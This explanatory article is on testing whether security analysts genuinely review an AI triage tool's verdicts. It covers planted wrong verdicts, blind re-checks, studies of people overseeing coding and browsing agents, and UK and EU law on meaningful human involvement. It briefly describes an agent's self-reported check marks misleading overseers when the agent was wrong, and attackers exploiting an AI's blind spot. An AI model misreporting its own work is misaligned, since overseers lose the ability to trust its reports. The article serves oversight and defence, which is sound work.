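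Attackers can also exploit a blind spot they know about. Suppose the old version of the AI labeled 10 of every 100 attacks benign and analysts caught seven of those, so three got through. The new version labels only one in 100 benign, because only one attack in 100 uses a method that fools it. If that method becomes popular and accounts for five attacks in 100, and analysts catch one of those five, four get through, one more than with the old version. A vendor that measured accuracy on last year's attacks would still report that the AI catches 99% of them.

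## How to tell real review from nominal review

A team has to run a test to find out whether its analysts have started catching fewer wrong verdicts, because its ordinary records won't show this. The approval rate, which the team probably already has, can't replace the test.

### Why the approval rate can't settle it

Suppose an AI gives 2,000 verdicts, 20 of them wrong, and four analysts each review the full set:

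| Analyst | Wrong verdicts overturned | Right verdicts overturned | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 20 | 0 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Catches half the errors | 10 | 0 | 99.5% | 50% |
| Objects only to right verdicts | 0 | 10 | 99.5% | 0% |
| Reads nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who reads nothing differ by a single percentage point.

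*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for dividing security work between people and AI, suggests comparing the overturn rate with the AI's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. This reasoning is sound over a long enough period. At the error rate above, an analyst who catches half the errors has a 61% chance of overturning nothing in 100 verdicts, but only a 5% chance in 600. The team also needs to know the AI's error rate, which it can learn only by having someone check the AI's verdicts.

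### Planting wrong verdicts

A team can test its analysts' review by planting wrong verdicts, as Bono did in Microsoft's phishing trial. The team picks alerts it knows are malicious, perhaps from past break-ins or from attacks its own staff simulated. It labels them "benign" with a suitable explanation, puts them in the queue and counts how many of the verdicts analysts overturn.

Waiting for enough natural errors to measure the detection rate takes too long. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 typically contains two defects, so missing one moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

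For a catch rate c measured on n seeded verdicts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(c(1 − c) ÷ n). Near a catch rate of 50%, that gives:

| Seeded verdicts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 20 percentage points either way |
| 100 | about 10 |
| 400 | about 5 |

A team that handles 1,000 verdicts a day and seeds one in 200 will collect 100 results in 20 days. Measuring individual analysts takes much longer. An analyst who reviews 100 verdicts a day would need 50 working days to see 25 seeds, and a 20-point gap between two analysts could still easily be due to chance.

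The formula accounts only for chance, not for the choice of seeds, which can matter more. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people supervising a coding agent fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. A tester who used only the first task would have thought they were good reviewers.

The mix of seeded errors should therefore resemble the AI's real mistakes. Suppose analysts catch 85% of obvious errors and 10% of convincing ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 47.5%, but if nine in ten of the AI's real errors are convincing, the true rate is 17.5%. If the team knows roughly how common each kind is, it can correct for this by measuring the catch rate for each kind separately and weighting the results.

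### Seeds that analysts can spot

An analyst may recognise a seed from details unrelated to the attack, such as a laptop the company scrapped last year or logs that stop abruptly. Borrowing the explanation from a similar harmless alert, as Bono did, makes a seed harder to recognise. Using the AI's own past mistakes also helps because they come with the explanations it wrote, but a team has only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

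A team can check whether the seeds stand out by also replaying some old alerts with correct verdicts. If analysts overturn far more of these than of ordinary correct verdicts, they are probably reacting to the replay. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise calls for flaw-free controls alongside the planted flaws. It also recommends keeping the test set secret and rotating it, because an attacker who learned its contents could work around them.

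Testing can also change the behaviour it measures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may account for some of the rise, but a catch rate measured just after analysts learn about a test is probably higher than their usual rate.

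The extra care may not last. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to spread seeds out and not put them right after an obvious AI mistake.

### Keeping the test safe and fair

If a team tests its analysts by reversing the AI's verdict on a live attack and nobody objects, the team closes the alert and could let in a real intruder. Test cases should come only from resolved or simulated incidents, and someone outside the shift should keep a list of them.

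Approving a seed must also have no effect outside the test. Otherwise, a false malicious verdict could lead an analyst to disconnect a working server, and an approved false benign one could teach the AI to dismiss similar alerts. Analysts may also start to treat odd-looking alerts as tests, so they must handle every alert as real. Anyone who wants to contact a user or shut something down should be able to ask the list-holder first.

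Participants in Microsoft's trial gave consent and were debriefed. Employees can't refuse as easily, and secret testing could make them feel trapped. A team can tell analysts beforehand that the queue will sometimes contain false verdicts, without revealing which ones, and go over the missed cases with them afterwards. Reporting results for the whole team is fairer than ranking people on 25 seeds each. A manager who wants individual scores should check local employment law first.

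### Investigating closed alerts again

Seeded errors show how analysts handle mistakes the team invented. To find actual errors that got through, a second analyst can investigate a random sample of closed alerts from the raw logs, without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's decision. Mixing in some known attacks helps, because an analyst who knows that every alert was closed as benign will expect to find nothing.

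This method needs large samples. If the second analyst finds no missed attacks among 300 closures, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a sample of that size would contain no misses about 5% of the time at that rate. At 10 to 20 minutes per alert, investigating 300 closures takes 50 to 100 hours. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 closures and 500 to 1,000 hours.

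A clean sample also leaves the catch rate very uncertain. The analyst who rightly overturned 10 of the 2,000 verdicts approved the other 1,990. If the miss rate is up to 1%, between 0 and about 20 of those approvals were wrong, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. The analyst actually missed 10 errors, and a sample of 300 approvals had about a one-in-five chance of containing none of them.

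The second analyst makes mistakes too. If they wrongly flag 2% of harmless closures, they will raise six false alarms in 300, possibly more than the number of real misses, so a third person should settle disagreements. If the log that would reveal an attack no longer exists, or the company never collected it, both analysts will miss the attack.

A team learns more from each missed attack if it records how the miss happened. For AI-generated research and code, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording what kind of human review an output received, how much AI assisted that review, how serious the defect was, and whether it was found during review or later. In a SOC, the same record would separate attacks that an analyst approved as benign from those that the AI closed automatically.

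### Hiding the verdict from some analysts

A catch rate of 50% could mean that the AI's verdict misleads analysts, or that the alerts are hard. A team can find out which by giving analysts the same seeded alerts and randomly choosing who sees the verdict. If both groups catch half, the verdict isn't misleading them, and the team may need better logs or training. In Microsoft's trial, the group without verdicts caught far more.

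Analysts in the second group should still get the evidence the AI gathered. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of seeing a verdict with the effect of collecting the logs by hand.

About 40 seeded cases in each group give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Microsoft's trial (54% against 83%). Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% with the same chance takes nearly 300 in each. The comparison doesn't show how often the AI is wrong or how many attacks get through.

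| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded wrong verdicts | Catch rate on known errors | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| Blind re-investigation | Share of closures that were wrong | Attacks that leave no trace in the logs; very rare misses |
| Comparison without the verdict | Effect of seeing the AI's answer | How many wrong verdicts there are |

None of the three covers attacks that never raise an alert. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on monitoring AI agents inside AI developers, proposes a measure that combines gaps in monitoring with failures by the AI monitor and by human reviewers. It reported in November that nobody had publicly shared a comparable test of the human reviewers at those companies.

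A SOC can do something similar by simulating whole attacks. Suppose it runs 100, and 20 raise no alert. Of the 80 that do, the AI calls 72 malicious, and analysts agree. It calls the other eight benign. If analysts catch four of those eight, their catch rate is 50%, and the SOC detects 76 of the 100 attacks. Perfect review would raise that to only 80, so this team would gain more from better detection rules.

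### What the logs can show

Logs cost nothing extra and cover every alert, but they record activity, which is only an indirect sign of review.

**Time to approval** is most useful when it is very short. An analyst who approves a verdict in two seconds can't have read the mail log, unless they already had it open. A long time proves little, because the analyst may have left the ticket open over lunch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of that gap must be time spent on the repair. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish tasks where the defect was fixed from those where it wasn't, and people who found defects spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

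**Sources opened** shows whether an analyst looked at evidence, but not whether it was the right evidence. The same study traced 71 tasks with a hidden defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

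Two more participants fixed their defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. For the clerk's Jakarta login, looking up the internet address again is like rerunning the example, whereas searching for a new mail-forwarding rule could prove the verdict wrong. A team could list one or two such checks for each type of alert and count how often analysts do them, though analysts who know about the count may open the log without reading it.

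**Comparing overturn rates for malicious and benign verdicts** can expose analysts who review one kind but rubber-stamp the other. If analysts overturn 20 of 1,000 verdicts, and all 20 are among the 100 malicious ones, they have overturned 20% of the malicious verdicts and none of the 900 benign ones. The benign verdicts may all have been right, so the team should plant some deliberately wrong benign verdicts to test whether analysts catch them.

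The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software by the UK's data-protection regulator, describes hiring managers who considered applicants with high scores but often only glanced at those with low scores before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as rubber-stamped, even though the managers properly reviewed other applicants in the same process.

### Why confidence is a poor measure

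Asking analysts how sure they are may be a poor substitute for testing them, although it would take much less work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who had missed a hidden defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Seeing their results after the first round didn't make their later ratings significantly more accurate.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were slightly more informative. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they caught. But finding a defect may make people feel more thorough. The ratings also didn't help compare people, because those who generally rated themselves higher didn't check more.

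A better display can raise confidence without improving review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged a web-browsing AI agent's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person used both the ordinary record of the agent's steps and a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and stated the agent's assumptions.

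| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when rightly rejecting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. With the new display, they found errors faster but were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they rejected one.

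In an earlier part of the research, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks in the new display may have added to false confidence, because the marks were based on the agent's own account even when it was wrong. An AI triage summary with ticks beside "VPN address confirmed" and "second login check passed" could have the same effect.

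These studies were small and covered programming and web searches. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that research on oversight relies heavily on artificial tasks and indirect measures. A SOC therefore has good reason to test its own analysts on its own alerts, since their confidence could conceivably be a better guide than it was in these studies.

### Legal tests of human involvement

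Data-protection law has its own version of the distinction between real and nominal review. In the UK, extra rules apply when an organisation makes a significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has legal effects or similarly serious ones. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published in March, advises that a reviewer should:

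- assess the decision before it takes effect, with a real ability to change it;
- have the authority and discretion to do so;
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the relevant data each time.

Checking only a sample of decisions fails this test because the rest go unchecked. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved. An analyst with 47 seconds per verdict would struggle to meet these criteria, whatever the ticket shows. If an organisation's review fails the test, it may still be able to use the system, but it must apply safeguards such as letting people contest the decision.

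The UK's new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). In the autumn, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on these rules, covering AI and automated decisions, as forthcoming.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers similar decisions. The Dutch regulator published guidance on it in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises one of the guidance's requirements as considering all relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used. In the clerk's case, that would mean checking evidence beyond the AI's summary, such as the mail log.

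Most security verdicts probably fall outside these rules. Closing an alert about the clerk's login as benign or resetting the clerk's password doesn't usually change the clerk's legal position or livelihood. A malicious verdict can have more serious effects if it locks a customer out of a bank account or leads an employer to suspend someone. The ICO gives automatically freezing a bank account over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant.

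In a closely related case, the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involved, in some cases over suspected fraud, so the drivers couldn't earn money. Uber said it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A company that lets an AI lock its workers' accounts after a verdict of "malicious" may face a similar argument if the lock stops them from working.

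Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each output, so supervising the system and checking a sample of its outputs might satisfy the article but fail the ICO's test.

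An ordinary alert-triage tool probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Security triage isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The tool could become high-risk if an employer also used it to monitor and evaluate staff. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a company with a high-risk tool should check the date now in force.

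Authority, training and time make real review possible, but a reviewer can have all three and still approve most wrong verdicts. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier advice from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate a genuine assessment. A record of the seeded errors that analysts caught would help to show that their assessment was genuine.
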